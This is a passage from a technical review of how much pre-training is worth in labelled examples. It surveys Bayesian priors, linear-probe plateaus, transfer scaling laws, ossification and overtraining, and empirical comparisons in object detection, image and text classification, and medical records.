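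The gains also varied between datasets. On photographs of 100 kinds of aircraft, with ten labels per kind, a simple prior with mean w⁰ and equal variance for all weights raised accuracy from 40.6% to 51.3%. With fifty labels per kind, accuracy was about 86% with or without it. On flowers and skin lesions, priors made little or no difference. Overall, the simple prior, which is essentially the penalty of Li and colleagues, did about as well as the one with the learned covariance. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, however, had found the learned covariance consistently better on CIFAR-100.

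Harvey and colleagues tested only single networks, without averaging, and only one source task. Still, their results suggest that the starting point accounts for more of the benefit of pre-training than Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues assumed. Of the two, only the explicit prior behaves as Bayesian theory predicts, and it added only a few points on most of these datasets.

### Why frozen features plateau

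A linear probe amounts to a much stricter prior. Freezing the network gives every weight outside the final classifier a variance of zero, which rules out any function that is not a linear combination of the network's outputs, or features. If the best function for the task is ruled out, more labels only bring the probe closer to the best function it can express. Similarly, a Bayesian whose prior rules out a heads probability above 60% will never estimate more than 60%, however many times they flip a coin whose true probability is 75%.

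*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) works out the plateau exactly for a linear model. Pre-training is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which unlabelled data vary most. The model keeps the top m of the p directions, then fits a linear regression on n labelled examples using only those m directions.

Suppose the labels have noise variance σ², and let S be the part of the labels' variance that depends on the discarded directions. If the downstream inputs vary equally in every direction and n is greater than m, the formula for the expected squared error on new examples reduces to

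(σ² + S) · n/(n − m)

As n grows, n/(n − m) approaches 1 and the error approaches σ² + S. In this regression, S acts as extra noise that more labels cannot remove. The scratch baseline, a regression on all p inputs, has error σ² · n/(n − p), which falls to σ².

For example, when p = 1,000, m = 50, σ² = 1 and S = 0.1, the frozen model's error with 1,500 labels is 1.14. The scratch baseline's is 3.0, because it has to estimate 1,000 coefficients from 1,500 examples. The two errors are equal at 10,500 labels. At 100,000, the frozen model has levelled off at 1.10 and the baseline has reached 1.01. Pre-training's reduction from 1,000 unknowns to 50 helps when labels are few, but it also causes the plateau.

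If the downstream inputs vary more in one direction than in others, some of the discarded signal is correlated with the directions the model kept, and the regression wrongly attributes it to them. This adds a further error, which Njaradi and colleagues call leaked signal, and it too persists however many labels there are. With unlimited labelled data, the error from estimating the coefficients disappears and only what pre-training discarded still matters, so discarding anything the task needs can only do harm.

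The best number of directions to keep therefore depends on how many labels are available. For a task that depends on the main direction of variation, Njaradi and colleagues find that a model should keep few directions if unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce, and nearly all of them if labels are plentiful. It should also keep nearly all of them if unlabelled data and labels are both scarce, because pre-training cannot then identify the right directions. The noisier the labels, the fewer directions it should keep.

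Njaradi and colleagues checked this on Pythia, a family of language models, by training linear probes to classify the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labelled sentences, models with longer pre-training did best when the probe used fewer directions. With larger datasets, the probe did best with all or nearly all of them. But with only about 100 sentences, the best number of directions was high again, which they attribute to a weak match between the task and the main directions of the pre-training data. Their theory assumes a linear task and data with a single dominant direction, and does not cover fine-tuning by gradient descent.

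Wang, Zablotchi and colleagues (2023), in *Cliff-Learning*, compared frozen and fully fine-tuned networks at many label budgets, using CLIP models, which learn from pairs of images and captions. On CIFAR-10, the error of linear probes on the frozen features levelled off as the number of labels grew. The error of fully fine-tuned networks did not, and with many labels its curve on logarithmic axes had about the same slope as the curve for training from scratch, but was lower. A small two-layer network trained on the frozen features also avoided the plateau, which suggests that the features contained useful information that a linear classifier could not use.

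Parallel lines on logarithmic axes mean that the scratch baseline needs the same multiple of labels at every budget to match the fine-tuned model, as with model B in the worked example. A Gaussian prior worth a fixed number of observations behaves like model A. So if the slopes really are equal, the benefit of full fine-tuning does not fade as the effect of such a prior does, even though the transfer gain shrinks. A lasting multiplier is possible in Bayesian statistics, for instance in singular models where two priors have different learning coefficients, but nobody has shown that this happens in CLIP.

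The slopes may be unreliable. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 validation images to decide when to stop fine-tuning but did not count them in n, which makes fine-tuning look better than it should when n is small. They also read some of the comparison curves off plots in other papers.

With few labels, the error can fall faster than any power law, which is called "cliff-learning". On CIFAR-10, a linear probe on one CLIP model reached human-level error, about 4.6%, with roughly a thousandth of the labels that training from scratch needs. On photographs of house numbers, the probe's error fell roughly as a power law instead. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by how well the prior matches the task, and illustrate this with a noiseless linear function of five inputs. Least squares, which assumes that the function is linear, learns it perfectly from five examples. A nearest-neighbour method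 predicts the value of the most similar example, and its error falls only as n^(−0.4) with n examples.

### Priors chosen for a label budget

A prior that suits ten labels can be a poor one for ten thousand, so one could design the prior for the number of labels available. *Deep Reference Priors* (Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari, 2022) does this with reference priors, which statisticians invented to let the data affect the conclusion as much as possible. The reference prior for n observations maximises the mutual information between the weights and the observations, which is the average distance (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the prior and the posterior.

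For one toss of a coin, this prior puts half its probability on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails, so a single toss shows which coin it is. For 10 or 50 tosses, the prior includes more possible values, closer together, and it approaches a smooth distribution as the number of tosses grows without limit. A few observations can distinguish only a few hypotheses, so there is no use in including more.

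But a prior suited to a small amount of data can fail badly when there is more. For example, seeing one head and one tail rules out both hypotheses in the one-toss prior.

To transfer from a source task, Gao and colleagues add a setting β that controls how much the source data count, from fully at 0 to not at all at 1. A β of 1 is appropriate if the two tasks are very different. In one experiment, both tasks involved sorting vehicles into five kinds, with 1,000 labels for the source task and 100 for the target task. The method reached 86% accuracy, compared with 66% for fine-tuning and 63% for training on the target labels alone. However, unlike fine-tuning, it also used unlabelled images from the target task, and a version with those images but no source data reached 75%.

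These experiments do not test whether the best prior depends on the label budget. For practical reasons, Gao and colleagues computed the prior for two observations regardless of the number of labels, and represented it with only four networks. In a related test with 1,000 labels, varying the number of observations from two to five changed accuracy by about one percentage point.

A developer can also keep several checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during pre-training, and choose among them for a given budget. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, score each checkpoint by its downstream free energy. They integrate exp(−nK(w)) over a small region of weights around the checkpoint, where K(w) is the loss on the downstream task, and take the negative logarithm. A low score means that many nearby weight settings do well on the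 task. For large n, the score is approximately

nK* + λ log n

where K* is the lowest downstream loss in the region and λ is a local version of Watanabe's learning coefficient, which measures complexity. The first term grows much faster than the second, so complexity matters less as labels accumulate. Suppose one checkpoint has a K* that is lower by 0.05 and a λ that is higher by 20. It has the better score only if n/log n is above 400, which takes about 3,200 labels. Below that, the simpler checkpoint is the better choice, even though it fits the task less well.

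Developers usually don't have the downstream data during pre-training, so Munn and Wei prove that a similar score, computed from the pre-training data, is an upper bound on the downstream score. The proof assumes that λ is no larger for the downstream task than for the pre-training task, and that nothing is vastly more common downstream than in pre-training. If a network saw only horses in pre-training and the downstream task is about cars, the bound is infinite and therefore useless.

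Munn and Wei tested the score with ResNet-18, which they pre-trained on 64 classes of photographs with many different training settings and then fine-tuned on 20 other classes. The correlation between the pre-training score and accuracy was −0.82 with 480 labels per class and −0.89 in tasks with five classes and five labels per class. Two other measures proposed for predicting transfer had correlations of −0.77 and −0.63 in the larger test but only −0.44 and −0.19 in the smaller one. The theoretical link between free energy and test error holds only when developers adapt the network by Bayesian averaging, which few do because it takes so much computation. Munn and Wei used ordinary gradient descent, so the case for using the score with standard fine-tuning rests on these correlations.

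## How many labelled examples is pre-training worth?

Statisticians can calculate how many observations a Gaussian prior is worth, but researchers have to measure the equivalent number for a pre-trained network by comparing learning curves. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) did this for language models and fitted the first scaling law for transfer, a formula that predicts what pre-training is worth from the size of the model and the amount of task data.

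### Effective data transferred

Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in Python code. The models trained from scratch learned only from Python. Others first learned from 24 billion characters of ordinary text, or from an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then trained on Python. Model sizes and dataset sizes each spanned four orders of magnitude. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the file is the right answer, so the label budget is the number of characters of Python, D_F.

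For each pre-trained model, they measured the labels saved relative to a scratch model of the same size, counted in characters of Python. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it closely followed

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode tokens and their positions. The fitted constants were:

| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
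|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Take a model with 40 million weights that pre-trains on text and then trains on 300,000 characters of Python. N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.68, so D_T is 19,000 × 774 × 9.68, or about 142 million characters. That is 475 times as much Python as the model saw. With 30 million characters, D_T rises to 326 million, but this is only 11 times D_F. (The label multiplier also counts D_F itself, which makes it 12.)

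These figures come from the fitted formula, and single measurements can differ a lot from it. To illustrate their method, Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 off the curves for the same model at 300,000 characters. Rounding in the published constants could explain a difference of about 20%, but not a factor of two.

A hundredfold increase in Python data thus raises D_T by a factor of 2.3 and cuts the ratio D_T/D_F by a factor of 44. A Bayesian prior of fixed size, like model A in the worked example, would have α = 0, because it saves the same number of labels at every budget. Model B, with its constant multiplier, would have α = 1. Both fitted values of α are much closer to model A's. The benefit of pre-training shrinks almost as fast as that of a fixed prior, although the number of characters saved keeps rising slowly.

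Adding other programming languages to the pre-training data raised k elevenfold and lowered α. The formula then gives the 40-million-weight model a ratio of about 1,800 at 300,000 characters and 28 at 30 million. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller α as meaning that the two kinds of data are closer.

The exponent β was the same for both kinds of pre-training, so the paper suggests that it depends only on the architecture and the target data. At this value of β, a model ten times larger gains 2.4 times as much effective data from pre-training. With a fixed amount of Python, larger models trained from scratch soon stop improving because they run out of data, whereas larger pre-trained models keep improving. As models grow, a scratch model therefore needs more and more Python to match a pre-trained one.

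Ordinary web text contains some Python, so part of the apparent transfer could have come from that Python. Before fine-tuning on Python, the larger text models predicted it about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore mixed that much Python into the text. If the models' skill had come from Python already in the text, adding the same amount again should have doubled the effective data. It rose 4.5-fold, so most of the original effect came from the rest of the text rather than from the Python in it.

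### Ossification

The formula applies only in the low-data regime, where the amount of Python is at most 10% of D(N). Hernandez and colleagues define D(N) as the amount of Python that brings a model with N weights to 99% of the performance it would reach with unlimited Python. The fit broke down above 10%, and they think one reason is that the learning curves for large datasets lie almost on top of each other, which makes D_T hard to estimate.

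With enough data, pre-training could even hurt performance. Models with about a million weights trained from scratch beat pre-trained ones of the same size once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pre-trained models could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times D(N). Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if pre-training had hardened the weights so that they no longer adapt well. Here D_T is negative, but the formula multiplies positive numbers, so it cannot give a negative result.

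Ossification seems different from the harm caused by the misleading Gaussian prior, which shrinks to nothing as measurements accumulate, and from the plateau of a linear probe, because full fine-tuning can change every weight. The pre-trained and scratch models have the same architecture, so the pre-trained one could in principle reach the better solution, but it did not do so in training. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that pre-training acted as a particularly bad starting point. They did not investigate whether better tuning would fix the problem, and they warn that large models may behave differently.

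They list other limits too. They took their training settings from earlier work on text, and on the smallest datasets training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned rise. Python was the only target, and they did not study supervised tasks, which need human-written labels.

D_T can be hard to measure on supervised tasks. In *LightPFP* (2025), pre-trained networks that predict energies and forces in atomic structures did almost as well after fine-tuning on 100 structures as on 1,529, and they beat networks trained from scratch at every dataset size. The learning curve for the networks trained from scratch was already starting to flatten, so it gave no clear estimate of how many more structures they would need to catch up.

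### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the amount of pre-training data. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a formula that includes it:

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here L is the loss on the downstream task, p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. The exponents are separate from those of Hernandez and colleagues. As p grows, A · p^(−α) goes to zero, leaving only G in the bracket. Barnett calls G the transfer gap because it limits how far pre-training can make up for scarce task data.

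Barnett took the form from earlier work on image classifiers and fitted it to 750 training runs. The runs started from 15 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and used five small datasets. The fitted value of G was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, 0.60 for emails from the energy company Enron, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for biographies of invented people.

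G is a poor measure of how unfamiliar a task is. The cat genome has a smaller gap than the textbook because, according to Barnett, the genome contains little that a model could learn. The Enron emails were part of Pythia's pre-training data, yet their gap is more than three times that of the mathematics papers, which appeared after the dataset was compiled.

Barnett's formula also conflicts with the one from Hernandez and colleagues on how the benefit of pre-training fades. With the constants for the fictional biographies, the bracket is 2.912 after 10,000 pre-training steps and 2.619 after 143,000, the end of Pythia's training. To match the final checkpoint, the earlier one needs (2.912/2.619)^(1/0.123), or about 2.4, times as much fine-tuning data. The amount of fine-tuning data, f, cancels out, so the multiplier is the same at every budget, as in model B. Unlimited pre-training would raise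 the multiplier only to about 2.8.

However, the fitted formula does not work for a model trained from scratch. Without pre-training, the bracket would be about 287, and the predicted loss after 1,000 fine-tuning examples would be above 100. A model that guesses at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 11. Barnett's constants can therefore be used to compare different amounts of pre-training, but not to calculate how many labels pre-training saves compared with training from scratch.

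### Scaling laws of 2025 and 2026

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, trained image classifiers with 2.5 to 38 million weights and varied both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data from 5% to 100%. Their formula for the error rate adds separate power laws for the pre-training data, the model size and the fine-tuning data. Under this formula, extra pre-training removes the same number of percentage points of error at every label budget, so the transfer gain never shrinks and the multiplier rises as the learning curve flattens.

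Two findings cast doubt on this formula. For CIFAR-10, the exponent for pre-training data was 10.1, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for the other three datasets. Taken literally, that exponent means doubling the pre-training data would divide its contribution to the error by more than 1,000. The formula is also a simple sum, which rules out any interaction between the quantities. But *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models of brain scans, found that extra pre-training data helped larger models more. This fits the positive β that Hernandez and colleagues found.

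*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) studied transfer between human languages. In its formula, the loss depends on an effective amount of data, which is the number of tokens in the target language plus a fraction τ of the tokens in other languages, with a correction for repeated text. A fixed amount of data in other languages is therefore worth a fixed number of target-language tokens, as a fixed Bayesian prior would be. On language mixtures not used for fitting, the full formula explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% for a version that counted only the target language.

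That formula describes models that learn several languages at once. Longpre and colleagues also fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language. Fine-tuning was better at first, but for models with 2 billion weights, training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. If other languages only ever added to the effective data, training from scratch could never have overtaken fine-tuning. The pattern resembles ossification in a far larger model, though Longpre and colleagues offer no explanation for it.

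They also estimate that the computation needed to reach the crossover grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of weights. Computation is proportional to N times the number of tokens, so the number of tokens at the crossover grows as N^0.65. A model ten times larger would need about 4.5 times as many tokens before training from scratch did better. Hernandez and colleagues also saw ossification in their smallest models.

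Together, these formulas give different answers to what happens to the multiplier:

| Formula | Effect of pre-training | Multiplier as task data grow |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | Adds effective data that grow slowly with task data | Falls, roughly as D_F^(−0.82) for text |
| Barnett | Shrinks the removable loss by a constant factor | Stays the same |
| Yang and colleagues | Subtracts a constant amount of error | Rises |
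| Longpre and colleagues | Adds a fixed amount of effective data | Falls towards 1 |

Later work does not confirm the power law for D_T, partly because the studies were designed differently. Only Hernandez and colleagues measured D_T directly against models trained from scratch over a wide range of budgets. Barnett, like Yang and colleagues, chose a functional form that fixes how the multiplier behaves before any fitting, so a good fit over a limited range is weak evidence for that behaviour.

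Direct comparisons give more support to the view that pre-training helps less as labelled data grows. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, in machine translation, pre-training data matter less when the fine-tuning set is large. It also found that its formulas could predict when there is enough fine-tuning data to skip pre-training.

Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026) come closest to repeating the Python experiment in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*. They pre-trained GPT-2 small (124 million weights) on web text and fine-tuned it on 2 to 67 million tokens of Python. With a fixed amount of web text, the fine-tuned model was ahead of a model trained from scratch when there was little Python data, and the gap gradually closed as the Python data grew.

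The result changed when they increased the web text along with the Python. The fine-tuned model's loss could then fall faster than the scratch model's over the smaller budgets, though the advantage weakened when both models made repeated passes over the Python. Their theory, which concerns linear regression with a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained coefficients, shows how the fine-tuned model's loss can fall faster. This requires the downstream inputs to vary mainly along far fewer directions than the pre-training inputs do, and the pre-training data to grow at a rate within a certain range.

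In one of their examples, the pre-training set grows as n^0.75. The error then falls as n^(−0.94) with pre-training and as n^(−0.88) without it, so the multiplier grows as about n^0.07. This is consistent with Hernandez and colleagues, because the benefit still fades when the amount of pre-training is fixed, as it is for a team that downloads one finished model and collects more labels.

### Overtraining

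All the scaling laws above assume that more pre-training data never hurts. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where it does. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on a dataset that teaches models to act as helpful assistants. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it matched a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens.

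Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It seems to happen because the weights become too easy to disturb, which is almost the opposite of ossification. When the researchers added random noise of the same size to the weights of small models, those with longer pre-training lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Early in pre-training, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but later the reverse is true.

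They reproduce this in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Each new feature improves the network but also adds a direction in which later weight changes can damage it. Since each feature is weaker than the one before, learning another eventually does more harm than good. Keeping the weights close to their pre-trained values delays that point but makes the network learn the new task less well.

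The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 2,500 for OLMo-1B when its decline began, so the test provides little evidence about whether larger models avoid the effect.

The learning rate, the size of each training step, may be the cause instead of the amount of data. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training, so the checkpoints trained on the most data also had the lowest learning rates. Springer and colleagues controlled for this in their small models by lowering the rate to zero by the end of every run, and the longer runs were still more fragile.

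Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate in pre-training causes much of the loss of general ability after fine-tuning. As the rate falls, a model can settle on weights where small changes alter its predictions a great deal. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, had a constant learning rate for most of pre-training. Its sensitivity to weight changes was flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. The loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in pre-training. The evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

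If the training recipe causes the problem, changing it should help, and several results suggest that it does. Rofin and colleagues found that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning preserves more of the model's general ability at the same training loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends not lowering the rate during pre-training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay in pre-training led to larger gains from fine-tuning, and that a model that was worse before fine-tuning could end up better after it.

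*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) changes only the switch from pre-training to fine-tuning. Overtrained models lost less performance when the training loss shifted gradually from the pre-training data to the new task, or when some pre-training examples stayed in the training data throughout fine-tuning. The number of labels a checkpoint is worth therefore depends on how developers adapt it as well as on how much data it was trained on.

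## Where do experiments show the gain shrinking?

The fitted formulas disagree about how the benefit of pre-training changes as labelled data grows. More direct evidence comes from experiments that train a pre-trained model and a baseline on several amounts of labelled data and compare their scores. Most of the best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2024, and newer models have replaced those tested. The results are still useful evidence of how the gain changes with the number of labels, but not of how large it is today.

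### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in a photograph and names the object. By 2018, most developers built detectors on networks that had first learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether this was necessary. They trained a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, on the COCO dataset, once starting from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. COCO has about 118,000 training photographs, with about seven labelled objects in each. They measured performance by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects and places the boxes accurately.

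The gain from pre-training depended heavily on training time. After 180,000 training steps, the scratch model scored 36.8 and the pre-trained one 40.3. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 and 41.1. If He and colleagues had used only the shorter schedule, they would have credited pre-training with a 3.5-point gain that disappears with longer training. They consider the longer schedule fair because the pre-trained network had already been trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, a hundred times each.

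They then cut the number of COCO photographs:

| Training photographs | Scratch AP | Pre-trained AP | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 0.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0.0 |
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | −0.2 |

The gain is about the same at 1,000 and 3,500 photographs, but the label multiplier falls from about 3.7 to about 1.6, and at 10,000 it is almost exactly 1. By interpolation between the rows, the scratch model needs about 3,700 photographs to match the pre-trained model's score at 1,000, and between 5,000 and 6,000 to match its score at 3,500. The number of photographs saved also falls, from about 2,700 at the smallest budget to almost none at 10,000, so the benefit fades faster than that of a fixed-size Bayesian prior. The curves meet while both models still have a lot to gain from more data, which is the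 early convergence that Newell and Deng describe.

With fewer than 118,000 photographs, the comparison is biased towards pre-training, because He and colleagues chose training settings that suited the pre-trained model and reused them for the scratch model. When they tuned the scratch model separately at 1,000 photographs, its score rose to 5.4, which cut the gain from pre-training to 4.5.

On a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, the model trained from scratch never caught up with the pre-trained model, scoring 77.6 against 82.7 with 15,000 photographs. On COCO, 10,000 photographs were enough for it to catch up, but VOC has only 2.3 labelled objects per photograph. He and colleagues suspect that having fewer objects has the same effect as having too few photographs. The totals are consistent with that, since VOC's 35,000 or so labelled objects fall between the 24,500 in 3,500 COCO photographs, where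 pre-training still helped, and the 70,000 in 10,000 photographs, where it did not.

In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) used COCO again, with a stronger network, EfficientNet-B7, and trained every model until it stopped improving. ImageNet pre-training raised the score by 2.6 points with 20% of the training images, but lowered it by 0.8 points with 50% and by 1.0 with all of them. This loss resembles the ossification of small language models.

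Those runs used the strongest of four levels of data augmentation. With all of COCO and only simple flips and crops, pre-training helped slightly, by 0.3 points. It hurt at the stronger levels, and hurt more with each one. Hoiem and colleagues found that augmentation works like extra labels, which could explain this pattern.

Better pre-training delayed the point where the gain turned into a loss. A second set of weights, from a network that had also learned from 300 million unlabelled images, added 5.2 points at 20% of COCO and 0.3 at 50%, but still lowered the score by 0.5 with the full dataset.

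Zoph and colleagues also used the ImageNet photographs for self-training. They trained a detector on COCO, had it label the ImageNet photographs, and trained a new model on both sets together. When the new model started from random weights, self-training added 3.4 points at 20% of COCO, 1.8 at 50% and 1.3 at 100%. This gain also shrank as labelled data grew, but it stayed positive. The ImageNet photographs were therefore still useful for detection at full data, but starting from ImageNet weights did not provide that benefit.

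The two studies differ on where the benefit ends. He and colleagues found that it was gone by 10,000 photographs, while Zoph and colleagues still found a gain of 2.6 points at about 24,000. The studies used different detectors, networks and augmentation, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. But the number of labels at which pre-training stops helping clearly depends on more than the dataset.

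### Image classification

Trinh, Luong and Le (2019), in *Selfie*, pre-trained most of a ResNet-50 by hiding patches of an image and having the network pick the patch that belongs in each gap. They then fine-tuned the whole network on 5% to 100% of the labels, and trained the same network from random weights for comparison. Each score is the average of five runs. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the results were:

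| Share of labels | Scratch accuracy | Pre-trained accuracy | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.6% | 46.7% | 11.1 |
| 10% | 59.6% | 61.9% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 65.7% | 67.1% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 76.9% | 77.0% | 0.1 |

Pre-training added 11.1 points with 5% of the labels, but doubling the labels would have helped the scratch model more, since it reached 59.6% with 10% of them. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale shows that pre-training had about the same effect as multiplying the labels by 1.4 at 5%, 1.3 at 10% and 1.2 at 20%. The gain fell by a factor of eight over this range, but the multiplier changed little and the number of labels saved rose from roughly 23,000 to 53,000. Most of the apparent collapse in the benefit comes from the scratch model's learning curve, which is very steep when labels are few and then flattens. These estimates rely on widely spaced points, especially the last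 one, which uses the gap between 20% and 100%.

Another reason for the gain to vanish at 100% is that the pre-trained network no longer sees extra images. Trinh and colleagues always pre-trained on the whole training set without its labels, so at 5% of the labels the pre-trained network had seen twenty times as many images as the scratch model. The amount of extra data therefore shrank as the label budget grew, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that the benefit rises sharply when there are at least ten times as many unlabelled images as labelled ones.

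Their results on CIFAR-10 showed a less clear pattern. The gains were 0.0 points with 5% of the labels, 1.0 with 8%, 0.8 with 20% and 0.2 with all of them. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so they show little except that this kind of pre-training did not help much on CIFAR-10.

Synthetic images let researchers add labels easily and control how hard the task is. Newell and Deng rendered pictures of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and aeroplanes, and varied the texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting. They produced 15 datasets, most with 240,000 images, and compared four self-supervised methods on four tasks: naming the object, judging its orientation, marking which pixels belong to which kind of object, and estimating depth. For every method, utility (the proportion of extra labels the scratch model needs to match the pre-trained one) was high with few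 labels and approached zero as labels were added.

The gain shrank even though the networks had pre-trained on the same kind of images as the downstream task, an advantage developers often cannot arrange. Utility was always higher for ResNet-50 than for the much smaller ResNet-9, partly because ResNet-50 did worse when trained from scratch on few labels, and partly because it did better once pre-trained.

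Newell and Deng think that pre-training mostly prevents overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. They argue that if it instead helped the network find better solutions that ordinary training misses, the benefit should persist even with many labels. Two other results support this view. With 1,000 COCO photographs, the detector that He and colleagues trained from scratch fitted its training images as well as the pre-trained one did, but scored far lower on new images. Trinh and colleagues found that their pre-trained networks usually fitted the training images less closely than the networks trained from scratch, but did better on the test set. A Bayesian prior also prevents overfitting, by ruling out solutions that fit the data by chance.

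The best pre-training method varied with the task. Contrastive Multiview Coding, which trains a network to match different colour channels of the same image, was best for classifying objects and estimating their orientation. Predicting how far an image had been rotated was best for labelling pixels, and a third method was best for estimating depth. Linear-probe accuracy did not reliably predict which method would work best. After full fine-tuning, the rotation method was consistently more useful for classifying objects than the method that was best for depth, even though its probe accuracy on the hardest dataset was only 33%, against 75% for the depth method. Freezing part of the network sometimes helped with 100 to 250 labels, but full fine-tuning always gave the best accuracy in the end.

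If labels gradually replace what pre-training supplies, the choice of pre-training data should also matter less as labels accumulate. Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, using three pre-training methods, seven pre-training datasets and nine downstream datasets. The choice of pre-training data was essential with a few labels per class, but mattered less as more labelled data became available for fine-tuning. The experiment compares pre-trained models with one another, so the differences between them could shrink while all of them still outperform a model trained from scratch.

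Quality also mattered more than quantity in the pre-training data. Entezari and colleagues needed about 2,000 times as much data from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, to match pre-training on labelled ImageNet images.

### Text classification

Wang, Khabsa and Ma (2020), in *To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain*, studied how well models predict a review's star rating from its text, a task with millions of labels. They compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model pre-trained by filling in hidden words, with an LSTM trained from scratch. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The table gives accuracy on Yelp reviews.

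| Training reviews (approx.) | LSTM | RoBERTa-Large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 67.4% | 76.4% | 9.1 |
| 600,000 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 4.2 |
| 3 million | 75.9% | 78.7% | 2.8 |
| 6 million | 76.4% | 78.9% | 2.5 |

On two sets of Amazon reviews, the gap fell from almost 5 points to 1.3. The smallest labelled set, 1% of the Yelp data, still contains 60,000 reviews, far more than most teams can afford to label. The experiment therefore did not test what happens with a few hundred or a few thousand labels.

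Measured in labels, the benefit of the pre-trained model still looks large. With 60,000 reviews, RoBERTa-Large was slightly more accurate than the LSTM with 6 million, so the LSTM needed about 90 or more times as many labels to match it. On the Amazon reviews, it needed 50 to 90 times as many. At every larger budget, RoBERTa-Large beat the LSTM's best score, so this ratio can't be measured. The accuracy gap shrank mainly because the LSTM had a lot of room to improve and RoBERTa-Large had little. These figures don't show that the LSTM would ever catch up.

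In Wang and colleagues' results, the gap narrows to within 1% only on the Amazon reviews, and only for LSTMs that used RoBERTa's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word. Their summary gives the 1% figure without these limits. Because they used RoBERTa's embeddings, those LSTMs did not learn entirely from scratch. The embeddings helped most when there was little data. On Yelp, a larger LSTM with RoBERTa's embeddings scored 70.8% with the least training data, about 3.5 points more than the plain LSTM, and its advantage fell to 0.8 points with all the data.

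The comparison also can't isolate the effect of pre-training, because RoBERTa-Large has 304 million weights and the LSTM has 4.8 million. A RoBERTa trained from scratch would have shown how much of the remaining 2.5 points comes from pre-training and how much from the design and size of the network. Wang and colleagues also used test-set accuracy to decide when to stop training, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. Neither problem affects their practical argument. The LSTMs ran at least 20 times faster than RoBERTa-Large, so a company with millions of labels might accept slightly lower accuracy.

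### Medical records

Few hospitals have millions of labels for any one task. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for prediction with few labels, built from the records of 6,739 patients at Stanford. Its 15 tasks include predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, whether a blood test will be abnormal, and whether a doctor will diagnose a given disease within the next year.

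The pre-trained model, CLMBR-T-base, had learned from the records of 2.57 million patients by predicting the next entry in each record, such as a diagnosis, prescription or test result. It was then frozen, and a linear probe was trained on its outputs. The baseline was boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions. It used counts of how often each entry appeared in a patient's record.

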